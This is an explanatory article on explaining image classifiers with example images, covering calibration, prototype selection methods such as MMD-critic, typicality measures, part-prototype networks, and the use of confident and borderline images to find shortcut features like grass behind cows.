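# Explaining image classifiers with example images: representative, confident, borderline and influential examples

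## What does it mean to explain an image classifier by showing examples?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "chicken" or "dog". People use classifiers to read handwritten digits, look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and identify the objects around a self-driving car. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters using a large collection of labelled images, so the developers get a program that classifies well but don't know which properties of an image it uses.

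A feature is a property of images that the classifier's output depends on, such as a texture, a shape or a background. Researchers in explainable AI try to find out, among other things, which features a model uses. One approach is to show a person some well-chosen images and let them work out what the images have in common. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, surveyed the methods that do this with "natural" examples, meaning real items from the training data. They prefer these to generated images because a real photograph is plausible by definition, and because a generator is itself a model that would also need explaining.

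### One image on its way through a classifier

*Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) describes a deep classifier as two parts in a row. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, the learned representation. A linear layer then weights and adds those numbers to produce one score per class. These scores are the logits. (The numbers in the representation need not match anything a person would recognise as a feature. If they did, there would be much less to explain.)

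Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit $o_j$ and divides by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, works this through for one image and three classes:

| | Cat | Chicken | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
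| Exponential | 2.72 | 9.03 | 1.35 |
| Probability | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Gradient, if the label is "chicken" | 0.21 | −0.31 | 0.10 |

The classifier predicts "chicken" with a confidence of 0.69, which is the probability it assigns to that class. The margin is the difference between the scores of the two highest-ranked classes, here 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, which makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable as cat. The textbook measures the margin from the true class instead, which makes it negative for wrong answers, but the version used here doesn't require a label. An image is borderline when two or more classes get nearly equal probability. Low confidence alone doesn't make an image borderline, because with a thousand classes, one class can get 0.40 while the other 0.60 is spread thinly over the remaining 999.

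During training, each image also has a label, and the loss measures how badly the prediction fits it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. If the image is labelled chicken, the loss is 0.37, and if it is labelled dog, the loss is 2.30. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes a step the other way. At the logits, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With the chicken label, a step of size 1 taken directly on the logits would move them to 0.79, 2.51 and 0.20 and raise the chicken's probability from 0.69 to 0.78. In practice, training passes the gradient back through the layers and takes a smaller step, which changes the parameters instead of the logits directly.

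The classifier uses the same parameters for all images, so a training step that improves the score of this chicken also changes the scores of every other image, improving some and worsening others. This is why it makes sense to ask how much one training image contributed to a prediction about another. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and several of the methods for answering that question require them.

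### Confidence is not the chance of being right

The 0.69 is a probability in the sense that the three numbers are positive and sum to one. The classifier may not be right 69% of the time when it outputs 0.69. How well its probabilities match its accuracy is called calibration, and this has to be measured. Dividing the three logits by 4 before applying softmax lowers the chicken's probability to 0.42, and multiplying them by 4 raises it to 0.99. Neither change affects the ranking of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses this kind of rescaling, with a single factor fitted on held-out data, to correct a model's average confidence without changing its predicted classes.

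The direction of the error has changed over the years. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an older 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, and it became widely accepted that neural networks are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newer designs ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were systematically underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer had a lower accuracy, 81.8%, but a smaller gap, 0.038. Rescaling cut ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016.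 On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks, old and new, were the better calibrated.

So two models may have quite different error rates at the same confidence, such as 0.9. This matters less than it might seem for choosing images, as long as readers don't take "the most confident images" to mean "the images the model is most likely to get right".

### Three ways to choose the images

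A prototype is an image chosen because it is typical of a class or of a whole dataset, and a criticism is an image chosen because the prototypes represent it badly. According to Poché and colleagues, most methods select prototypes without using the model. These prototypes show what the data look like, which can help a person guess what the model has learned but doesn't show it directly. For example, a classifier trained on cows in meadows may have learned to rely on the meadows. Prototypes can involve the model if someone runs them through it to look for errors, or selects them by their position in its learned representation, where two images are close if the network encodes them similarly.

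Another way is to run the finished classifier on a collection of images and sort them by confidence or margin. The images at the top are the clearest cases according to the model's scores, and the borderline images are those near the boundary between classes. This requires only the model's outputs, and the images need not come from the training set. It shows how the finished model behaves, but not how it came to behave that way.

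Influential examples are training images chosen by how much they contributed to a given prediction. Scoring images this way is called training data attribution. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one image, retrains the model from scratch, and measures how the prediction changes. With more than a million training images, this would take more than a million training runs, so researchers approximate it with methods such as TracIn, which uses gradients at saved checkpoints. Poché and colleagues point out that developers can use influential examples, unlike the other kinds, to learn how to alter the model by altering its data. They also judge influential examples harder to interpret.

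A second, independent distinction is whether an explanation concerns a single prediction (why did the model classify this photograph as a cow?) or the whole model (what does it classify as a cow in general?). The survey calls these local and global explanations. Prototypes and lists of confident images are mostly global. Influence can be either, since one can ask which training images mattered for this photograph or for the model overall. Drawing a global conclusion from local explanations takes an extra argument, because the training images that mattered for one cow may have little in common with those that mattered for the next.

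### Six cows on grass

Suppose the six images with the highest cow probability all show a brown cow standing in a green meadow. What feature does the classifier use? "Cow shape" fits all six. So does "grass", and so does plain "green". Looking longer at the six images will not help, and neither will sixty more of the same kind. The candidates only come apart on images where the properties do:

| New image | If the feature is cow shape | If it is grass | If it is green |
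|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | cow | not cow | not cow |
| Empty green meadow | not cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on dry yellow grass | cow | cow | not cow |
| Green garage door | not cow | not cow | cow |

Real classifiers are more complicated than the table, because a logit is a sum and several features can each add to it. This makes the six images even less informative. If cow shape and grass both raise the cow score, the images at the top of the list will tend to have both, so sorting by confidence selects images where the two features occur together, when one would want to see them separately.

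The example is realistic. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) reports a trained model that recognised a cow on grass but did poorly on a cow at home. Grass is a shortcut feature here, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many more cases, including a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

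They also built a toy example that makes the ambiguity clear. A small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore sort the images correctly: go by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. All three give the same answers on test images made the same way, so a perfect test score does not show which one the network uses. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had been using location. A person shown the training images would probably have said it used shape, because that is how people tell stars from moons. Poché and colleagues mention the same problem with pairs of similar images. If both objects are red and round, a viewer may think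 the colour matters while the model relies on the roundness.

In *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, the philosopher Mann (2024) uses Catherine Elgin's theory of exemplification to explain what is missing in these cases. Any image has countless properties, but as an example it exemplifies only the ones it is used to point out. A paint company's colour card has a size and a weight, but nobody takes it as an example of either. A photograph of a robin on a birch can be an example of "robin" in one context and of "birch" in another. According to Mann, an example helps a person understand a class only if the person can tell which properties it exemplifies.

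Mann separates two things the viewer has to get right: which properties the example is meant to show, and which group of images it stands for (typical robins, all robins, or some minority of them). For the cows, a caption such as "the six images with the highest cow probability" largely settles the group but doesn't help the viewer identify the property. This seems to be true of example images in general, since a viewer who knows how the images were selected still has to guess which feature they are meant to show.

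Mann uses the term "samples" for examples that are easy to misread in this way, and compares them to a cluttered photograph of an atypical bird among other birds. "Exemplars" are examples that somebody has chosen or designed to make the relevant properties stand out, like a field guide's drawing of a typical bird, which may have small arrows pointing to its distinguishing marks. According to Mann's review, most methods for explaining image classifiers produce samples.

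The illustrator of a field guide knows what distinguishes a robin before drawing it, but nobody knows in advance what distinguishes a "cow" for the classifier, so nobody knows where to draw the arrows. A more modest remedy, which Mann also recommends, is contrast. A robin next to a red-breasted flycatcher shows what to look for. Similarly, one can put a cow on grass next to a cow on sand and report the classifier's probability for each. This requires a list of suspected features, but not knowledge of which of them the classifier uses. It can miss a feature that nobody thought to list.

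### What would count as success

Two conditions seem reasonable, and a set of examples can meet either without the other.

To explain a classifier, the examples have to reflect that particular model. One check is to imagine replacing it with a different classifier trained on the same photographs. Prototypes selected from the photographs alone would stay the same, so they cannot by themselves explain what is particular to either classifier. Confident images and influential images can change, but that alone does not show that they explain the model. Poché and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to establish that a method really explains a model's decisions or inner workings.

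The feature that a person infers from the examples must also predict what the classifier does with new images. Someone who looks at the six cows and concludes "grass" should expect a high cow probability for the empty meadow and a low one for the beach, and both are easy to check. The new images must include some for which the candidate features lead to different predictions, because on more cows in meadows the person who said "shape" and the person who said "grass" will both be right every time. Only user studies can settle whether people can make such predictions from example images. This is different from whether people find the images convincing, since six clear photographs of cows would probably convince most people that the classifier recognises cows, whether or not they could predict its outputs.

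## How are representative images chosen, and what do they represent?

A typical image resembles many others, so methods for finding prototypes need a way to measure how similar two images are. Suppose for now that each image is already a point in some space, with similar images close together. Where that space comes from matters more than which method is used.

### k-medoids

The simplest method is k-medoids. The user picks a number k, and the algorithm looks for the k images, called medoids, that make the total distance from each image to its nearest medoid as small as possible. A medoid is always a real image from the collection. (The average of a thousand cow photographs would be a brown and green blur.)

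This example uses six photographs of cows, placed on a line to keep the arithmetic easy. A, B and C show cows in a meadow, D and E show cows on a beach, and F shows a cow in a living room.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

With k = 2, the medoids are B and E, and the total distance is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 6. The algorithm puts F, the living-room cow, in the beach group, and a person who sees only B and E can't tell that F exists.

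### MMD-critic

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argued that prototypes alone give people too simple a picture of a dataset. Its method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes first and then criticisms.

It uses a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that turns the distance between two images into a similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. It equals 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for distant ones. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, cows one step apart on the line have a similarity of 0.61, two steps 0.14, and three steps 0.01. Cows further apart have a similarity of almost zero.

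The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how much two sets of images differ. For a dataset of $n$ images $x_i$ and a set of $m$ prototypes $z_j$, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many images. The third penalises prototypes that resemble each other, so the method does not choose them all from the biggest group. If the prototypes were the whole dataset, the three terms would cancel to zero.

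Trying every possible set of prototypes would take far too long on a large dataset, so MMD-critic adds them greedily, one at a time, each time taking the image that gives the lowest MMD². To find criticisms, it then computes the witness function for the remaining images:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x, z_j)$$

This is the average similarity of $x$ to the dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means that the prototypes neglect the region around $x$, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent it. MMD-critic looks for large values of either sign. For the six cows:

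| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD² with this image as the only prototype | 0.70 | **0.54** | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| MMD² with B and this image | 0.420 | – | 0.420 | 0.139 | **0.137** | 0.239 |
| Witness function, given B and E | −0.013 | – | −0.013 | −0.035 | – | **0.163** |

B comes first because it has two close neighbours. A and C would be poor second choices because they are so similar to B, and E is a slightly better choice than D because it is a little closer to F. F then has by far the largest witness value and becomes the criticism. When the user asks for several criticisms, MMD-critic adds a term that is higher for a varied set (the log-determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix), which discourages it from returning near-copies of the same odd photograph.

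Choosing one image at a time can miss the best combination. Kim and colleagues proved that the greedy search reaches at least a fixed fraction of the best value of their objective if the kernel meets certain conditions. Jitkrittum (2017), in lecture slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, lists a strict set of sufficient conditions. For six images, the similarity between any two different images must be at most 1/273. The similarity between the meadow cows is far above that limit, but a check of all 15 pairs shows that B and E are still the best pair.

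In the toy example, the prototypes happen to be the same as the medoids, but k-medoids can return an outlier as a "typical" image. If F moves from position 10 to position 30, the medoids become C and F, because leaving F without a nearby medoid would add too much to the total distance. MMD-critic instead picks B and D and keeps F as the criticism, because one isolated image counts for a sixth of the dataset however far away it is. Whether an image is a prototype or a criticism also depends on how many prototypes the user asks for. With F back at position 10, asking for three prototypes instead of two makes F the third and lowers MMD² to 0.074, even though F, the living-room cow, is no more typical than before.

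### What the experiments showed

Kim and colleagues first tested the prototypes on USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, by building a classifier that gives each new digit the label of the closest prototype. As Jitkrittum reproduces the results, the classifier's error was comparable to or lower than that of k-medoids and an earlier prototype-selection method. The advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes, where the error fell quickly. The prototypes covered many of the common ways to write each digit, and the criticisms were visibly odd digits.

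When applied to photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, MMD-critic selected criticisms that included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. The costumes show why criticisms are useful, because they are unusual but probably not rare, and a person who saw only the prototypes would not expect them.

A pilot study then tested people. In each question, participants saw six groups of related animals, such as red fox and kit fox, and had to say which group a new photograph belonged to. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice.

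| Images shown for each group | Correct | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 points | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41 points | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 38 points | 1.31 |
| All 100 images | 56% | 33 points | 1.86 |

The first three conditions used the same number of images, so participants did not see more images when criticisms were included. But the paper reports only four participants (one of the slides gives three), and with so few people and such large standard deviations, the 12.5-point difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance. The advantage of selected images over random ones is more encouraging, at 20 points or more, but it comes from the same few people. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one.

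The NIPS reviewers of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) found other gaps. One noted that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms, a condition the study did not include. Another thought the criticism step looked like a method for finding outliers and objected that the paper did not compare it with other such methods.

A more basic limit is that the participants learned ImageNet's own categories, not a classifier's predictions. The study is weak evidence that prototypes and criticisms help people understand a dataset, and it did not test whether they help people understand a classifier.

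### Which space?

On the digits, MMD-critic compared raw pixels. Pixel distance is an odd measure of similarity, because a blank image can be closer to a handwritten "1" than the same "1" moved over by one pixel. If the "1" is a single column of 20 white pixels (value 1) on black (value 0), moving it one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, so the distance to the original is √40, or about 6.3. Removing the stroke changes only 20 pixels, so the distance is √20, or about 4.5.

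The problem is worse for photographs, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, most of which may belong to the background. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) notes that MMD leaves the choice of features to the user, and that its power to tell two sets apart can drop quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

Kim and colleagues represented each dog image as a list of 2,048 numbers from a trained neural network, and later work involving a classifier has mostly used network features too. *USAD* (2026) reports that existing methods which use MMD to detect images altered to fool a classifier compute it on that classifier's penultimate layer rather than on pixels. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic to choose prototypes for visual concepts, such as an eye or a mouth, that it extracts from the internal maps of a convolutional network.

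What prototypes can explain depends on the space in which distances are measured. Prototypes selected by pixel distance describe only the dataset, whereas those selected by distance in a classifier's own representation can change when the classifier does. If black-and-white dogs stand out as criticisms in one network's representation but not in another's, that suggests the first network encodes colour more strongly.

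Even if a network encodes a property, it may not use it to classify images, because the final linear layer can give some of the numbers in the representation a weight of zero. Suppose a network represents each image by its brightness and the presence of horns, but the cow score depends only on the horns. If the photographs vary mostly in brightness, the two prototypes will be a bright cow and a dark cow, and a viewer might reasonably conclude that the classifier uses brightness.

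A prototype shows what is common in a class, which may or may not be what the network's decision depends on. Suppose that both the cows and the horses in a dataset stand in meadows, and that a meadow adds 2 to both logits. A cow photograph that would have logits of 3 for cow and 1 for horse without the meadow has logits of 5 and 3 with it, and softmax gives cow a probability of 0.88 either way. The meadow appears in every prototype of both classes, and the network detects it, but it doesn't affect which of the two the network predicts. Conversely, the metal token that helped the pneumonia detector identify the hospital is small enough that a person looking at typical scans could easily overlook it.

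### Several measures of typicality

Representative images can also be chosen by how trained models behave on them, rather than by where they lie in a fixed space. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) compared five measures of this behavior on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet.

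| Measure | An image ranks as typical if |
|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | only a large change to its pixels will alter the predicted class |
| Holdout retraining | the prediction barely moves when the model trains further on other data |
| Ensemble agreement | models of different sizes, trained on different subsets, give it similar probabilities |
| Confidence | those models on average give their top class a high probability |
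| Privacy | models still classify it correctly after training with noise that masks individual examples |

The five rankings correlated strongly. Agreement and confidence matched most closely, which is unsurprising because both come from the outputs of the same kind of ensemble. Adversarial distance and holdout retraining also matched very closely on the three smaller datasets. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both measure how far an image lies from the decision boundary, with adversarial distance moving the image and holdout retraining moving the boundary. On ImageNet, adversarial distance matched agreement and confidence more closely than it matched holdout retraining.

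Carlini and colleagues deliberately kept measures that gave much the same ranking across architectures and training settings, so the five measures shouldn't be read as independent views of one classifier. They dropped one measure, based on the size of the loss gradient, because it varied too much between trained models, and another, based on when in training a model learns an image, because it varied between architectures. They describe what the remaining measures capture as consistent properties of "the training data, and not the model". That is useful for cleaning a dataset, but a ranking that hardly changes between classifiers can't reveal much about what is particular to one of them. The networks were all convolutional designs from 2019 or earlier. Hekler and colleagues later found that newer designs tend to be less confident, but lower confidence on all images need not change their order.

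Carlini and colleagues also asked about 400 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick either the best or the worst example from grids of nine random images from one class. The workers' choices correlated with all five measures. For instance, 25% of the choices for the worst MNIST digit came from the bottom tenth of the ranking by adversarial distance. Random picking would give 10%, and perfect agreement would give about 61%, because only that share of grids contains an image from the bottom tenth. The workers therefore agreed with this measure more than chance would predict, but only moderately.

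In a side study, 50 workers who saw identical grids agreed 80% of the time on the worst image but only 27% on the best, where chance would give 11%. People seem to recognize a bad example, but many images are good examples and none stands out as the most typical. This is a reason not to read much into why a method chose one prototype over another.

The images on which the measures disagree are in some ways more informative. Some Fashion-MNIST "shirts" look like dresses or shorts. The ensembles classified these images with high confidence, but the images lay close to the decision boundary and noisy training failed to learn them, which suggests that the models had memorised them as exceptions. Another group did well on every measure except privacy. In MNIST, this group included every training image of a "1" with serifs, which is a legitimate but uncommon way to write the digit. A single typicality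 score would class both the odd shirts and the serif 1s as "atypical", although only the shirts may be labelling errors.

Typical images are not necessarily the best ones to learn from. When Carlini and colleagues trained on only 5,000 images, the least typical MNIST digits gave the highest accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, where many outliers are ambiguous or mislabelled, the best 5,000 images started at the 60th percentile of typicality and gave 77% accuracy.

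### Networks with built-in prototypes

All the methods so far pick images for an existing classifier, which may not use them in its decisions. Part-prototype networks are designed so that the classifier must use its representative images. The first, ProtoPNet, dates from 2019. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on ProtoPNet and its successors.

ProtoPNet turns an image into a grid with a list of numbers at each location. It also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length. The network compares every prototype with every location and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities, with only positive weights. Training periodically replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest patch from a training image, so that a person can view the prototype as an image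 patch. The resulting explanation has the form "this beak looks like that beak, and this wing like that wing".

This deals with the problem of the bright and dark cows because the prototypes contribute to the score, but it works only for a network with this design, not for an ordinary classifier. Elhadri and colleagues list many faults, several of which also occur with whole images.

The main limitation is that a match does not show which feature matched. If the network scores two patches of plumage as similar, it may be responding to colour, texture or shape, and each patch is a rectangle that often contains more than one thing. In one example from the survey, a related model gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may not look alike to a person. The highlighted region can also differ from the region that determines the score, which the survey calls spatial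 misalignment.

Many prototypes are redundant or irrelevant. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, trained a ProtoPNet on 200 bird species with ten prototypes for each. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed the neck. For the red-breasted merganser, two showed the neck and two showed the background. ProtoTree, a successor, needed only a tenth as many prototypes, but they were not tied to particular classes and were often hard to interpret on their own. In their user study, participants did not find many of the prototypes useful.

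Elhadri and colleagues add that retraining the same model can produce different prototypes, that training is often slower and less stable than for ordinary networks, and that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate the explanations. These problems may be part of the reason that publications, by their count, rose until 2023 and then declined, although they mention that their search method may account for some of this.

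A prototype that shows the background may be a faulty explanation, or it may accurately reveal a fault in the model. The survey describes a network for skin lesions with a prototype that showed coloured patches, which appeared only in the photographs of benign lesions. The network had learned to use the patches as a shortcut, and a person could see this from the prototype. For less obvious cases, Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of the image at a time, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches.

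## What do the most confident and the borderline images in a dataset show?

Researchers can also choose example images using the classifier's own scores. Sorting a collection by the score for each class gives three useful groups: the top-scoring images, the borderline images, and the confident errors, which are images of something else that score high for the class. Researchers can then name a property that the top images share and the borderline ones lack, and test whether it affects the score, either by changing only that property in an image or by finding new images in which the property and the object occur separately.

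### Cows and dogs

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cow and dog, and its logits always differ by

$$\text{cow logit} - \text{dog logit} = 3s + 4g - 3$$

where $s$ is how much of a cow's shape is visible, from 0 to 1, and $g$ is how much of the background is grass, also from 0 to 1. The person investigating doesn't know this formula. They see only the photographs and the scores.

| Photograph | $s$ | $g$ | Cow minus dog | Cow probability |
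|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Large brown dog in a meadow | 0.6 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| Cow in a meadow, half behind a fence | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Cow on a beach with some dune grass | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Cow on a bare beach | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cow on a bare beach, partly behind a boat | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Dog on a bare beach | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |

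The cows that the classifier labels most confidently stand in grass, the borderline cows stand on sand, and the confident error is a dog in a meadow, labeled "cow". The obvious explanation is that the classifier uses grass as evidence for "cow", but the images fit equally well with it using sand as evidence for "dog".

Editing the photograph of the cow on a bare beach shows that the missing grass lowers the cow probability and the sand doesn't. Replacing the sand with tarmac leaves the probability at 0.50, while replacing it with grass raises it to 0.98. A photograph of an empty meadow, selected rather than edited, also shows the effect of grass, because it gets 0.73 for "cow" with no cow in it. The classifier doesn't detect only grass, since the probability is 0.98 with a cow on the grass and 0.73 without one.

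The most confident images show a combination that suffices for a high score, here a whole cow on a lot of grass, but not how much each part contributes. Near the border, the evidence for the two classes almost cancels, so a small difference can change the prediction. Hiding a tenth of the cow always lowers the logit difference by 0.3. In the meadow, this lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.976, while on the beach, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.43 and changes the predicted class. Comparing similar images on either side of the border is therefore a good way to find out which differences change the prediction.

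Real lists are messier than this one. *NeuroInspect* (2023) found that the top images for a single neuron (one number in a network's representation) can show several concepts with quite distant meanings. A person who looks at only a few may settle on one concept and miss the rest. The same could easily happen with a class that has several common settings, such as cows in meadows and in barns.

### Which score to sort by

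Sorting images by probability works badly for the most confident ones. With two classes, a logit difference of 7 gives a probability of 0.9991 and a difference of 14 gives 0.9999992. Above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so those images tie. Logits don't saturate like this. For a related reason, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) converts confidence back to a logit scale to make the distribution easier to see.

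*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) lists several alternatives, including the highest logit, the margin between the top two logits, the margin between the top two probabilities, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. With more than two classes, these can disagree about which image is the most confident:

| Logits for four classes | Highest probability | Logit margin | Highest logit |
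|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0, 0 | **0.87** | 2 | 5 |
| 5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.80 | **2.5** | 5 |
| 9, 8, 0, 0 | 0.73 | 1 | **9** |

The image with the highest logit is also the closest to being borderline, so the logit is a poor measure of how clear a case is. It is still useful for finding out what raises the cow score, whereas the margin is better for finding out what favours cow over the runner-up. (A meadow that adds 2 to both "cow" and "horse" affects only the logit.)

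Another advantage of margins is that multiplying all the logits by 3 leaves the margins in the same order. The order of the probabilities changes, with the image in the second row now higher than the one in the first (0.9983 against 0.9975). So recalibrating a classifier can change which images are "the most confident" when they are ranked by probability.

If the softmax probabilities were the true probabilities of each class, the highest probability would be the best score for separating correct from incorrect predictions, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* notes. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that the logit margin is equally good when the runner-up gets nearly all of the remaining probability. Choosing images to look at is a different task, though, and the margin seems the safer default for it.

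Whichever score one uses, the highest-ranked images can still be misclassified, and the relation between confidence and accuracy depends on the collection. When Hekler and colleagues tested networks on corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy. Older networks became even more overconfident, while ConvNeXt stayed underconfident. Rescaling the confidences didn't reliably help. For the newer network EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.034 at the strongest level of corruption. A confidence of 0.9 on photographs from the web may therefore not indicate the same accuracy as it did on the original test set.

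### Borderline for the classifier or for people?

An image can be borderline because it is ambiguous to everyone, because it is unfamiliar to the classifier, or because similar training images had wrong labels. The classifier's score is the same in each case, so telling these causes apart requires asking people.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people recruited online, about 51 for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how people's choices for each image divide among the ten classes. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which the researchers considered an advantage because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs.

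Comparing people's choices with the classifier's probabilities gives a rough way to sort the cases:

| People's choices | Classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Split between cat and dog | Split between cat and dog | The image is ambiguous |
| Nearly all "cat" | Split between cat and dog | The image is unfamiliar, or lacks something the classifier relies on |
| Nearly all "dog", but the label is "cat" | Confident in "dog" | The label is wrong |
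| Split between cat and dog | Confident in "cat" | The classifier uses a cue that people don't, or has learned to reproduce a single label |

The second row is the most useful for finding shortcut features. The cow on the bare beach belongs there because people can easily tell it is a cow.

People agree on the labels of most CIFAR-10 images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computed an uncertainty score from human judgements, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. As classifiers became more accurate, their remaining errors tended to be on images with higher human uncertainty. A larger share of a very accurate classifier's errors may therefore reveal more about the images than about the features the classifier uses.

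The case in the last row of the table is probably common, because standard training labels leave out disagreement between people. If 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog, the majority label is "cat", just as it would be if everyone agreed. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary labels did not reproduce human uncertainty. Networks trained on the full distribution of people's answers were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

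Recalibration doesn't remove the problem if it uses the same majority labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset with one ambiguous group. Standard rescaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the error against labels drawn from the full distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, rescaling divided the logits by 2.03 when fitted to majority labels and by 3.18 when fitted to human label distributions. With two classes and a logit difference of 6, these divisors give confidences of 0.95 and 0.87.

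CIFAR-10H also has limits. An even split among 51 judgements has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and some of the disagreement comes from the small size of the images rather than from the objects in them. Confident errors also need checking before anyone draws conclusions from them. In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found few confident errors or ambiguous images in three standard test sets, and most of those they found came from wrong labels.

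### Bird feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus

Two large studies looked for shortcut features by ranking ImageNet images, but not by total class score, which favours images where object and background occur together. In the cow example, sorting by the grass term alone would put empty meadows next to cows in meadows. A real network has no ready-made grass term, so the researchers had to find a substitute.

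In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) multiplied each of the 2,048 numbers in a network's representation by its weight in the logit, or score, for a class. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of these weighted numbers that vary most across the training images of that class. The logit equals a constant plus a contribution from each component, so one can sort the images by any single contribution.

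The study used an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Altering a plain grey image to increase one component of such a network often produces a recognisable picture. For each class, a person looked at ten components, each with its generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heat maps of the relevant regions. The person marked a component as spurious if all of these mainly showed something other than the class object. Going through all thousand classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

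For the class "hummingbird", the top-ranked images for one component showed bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one is visible in another 15%.

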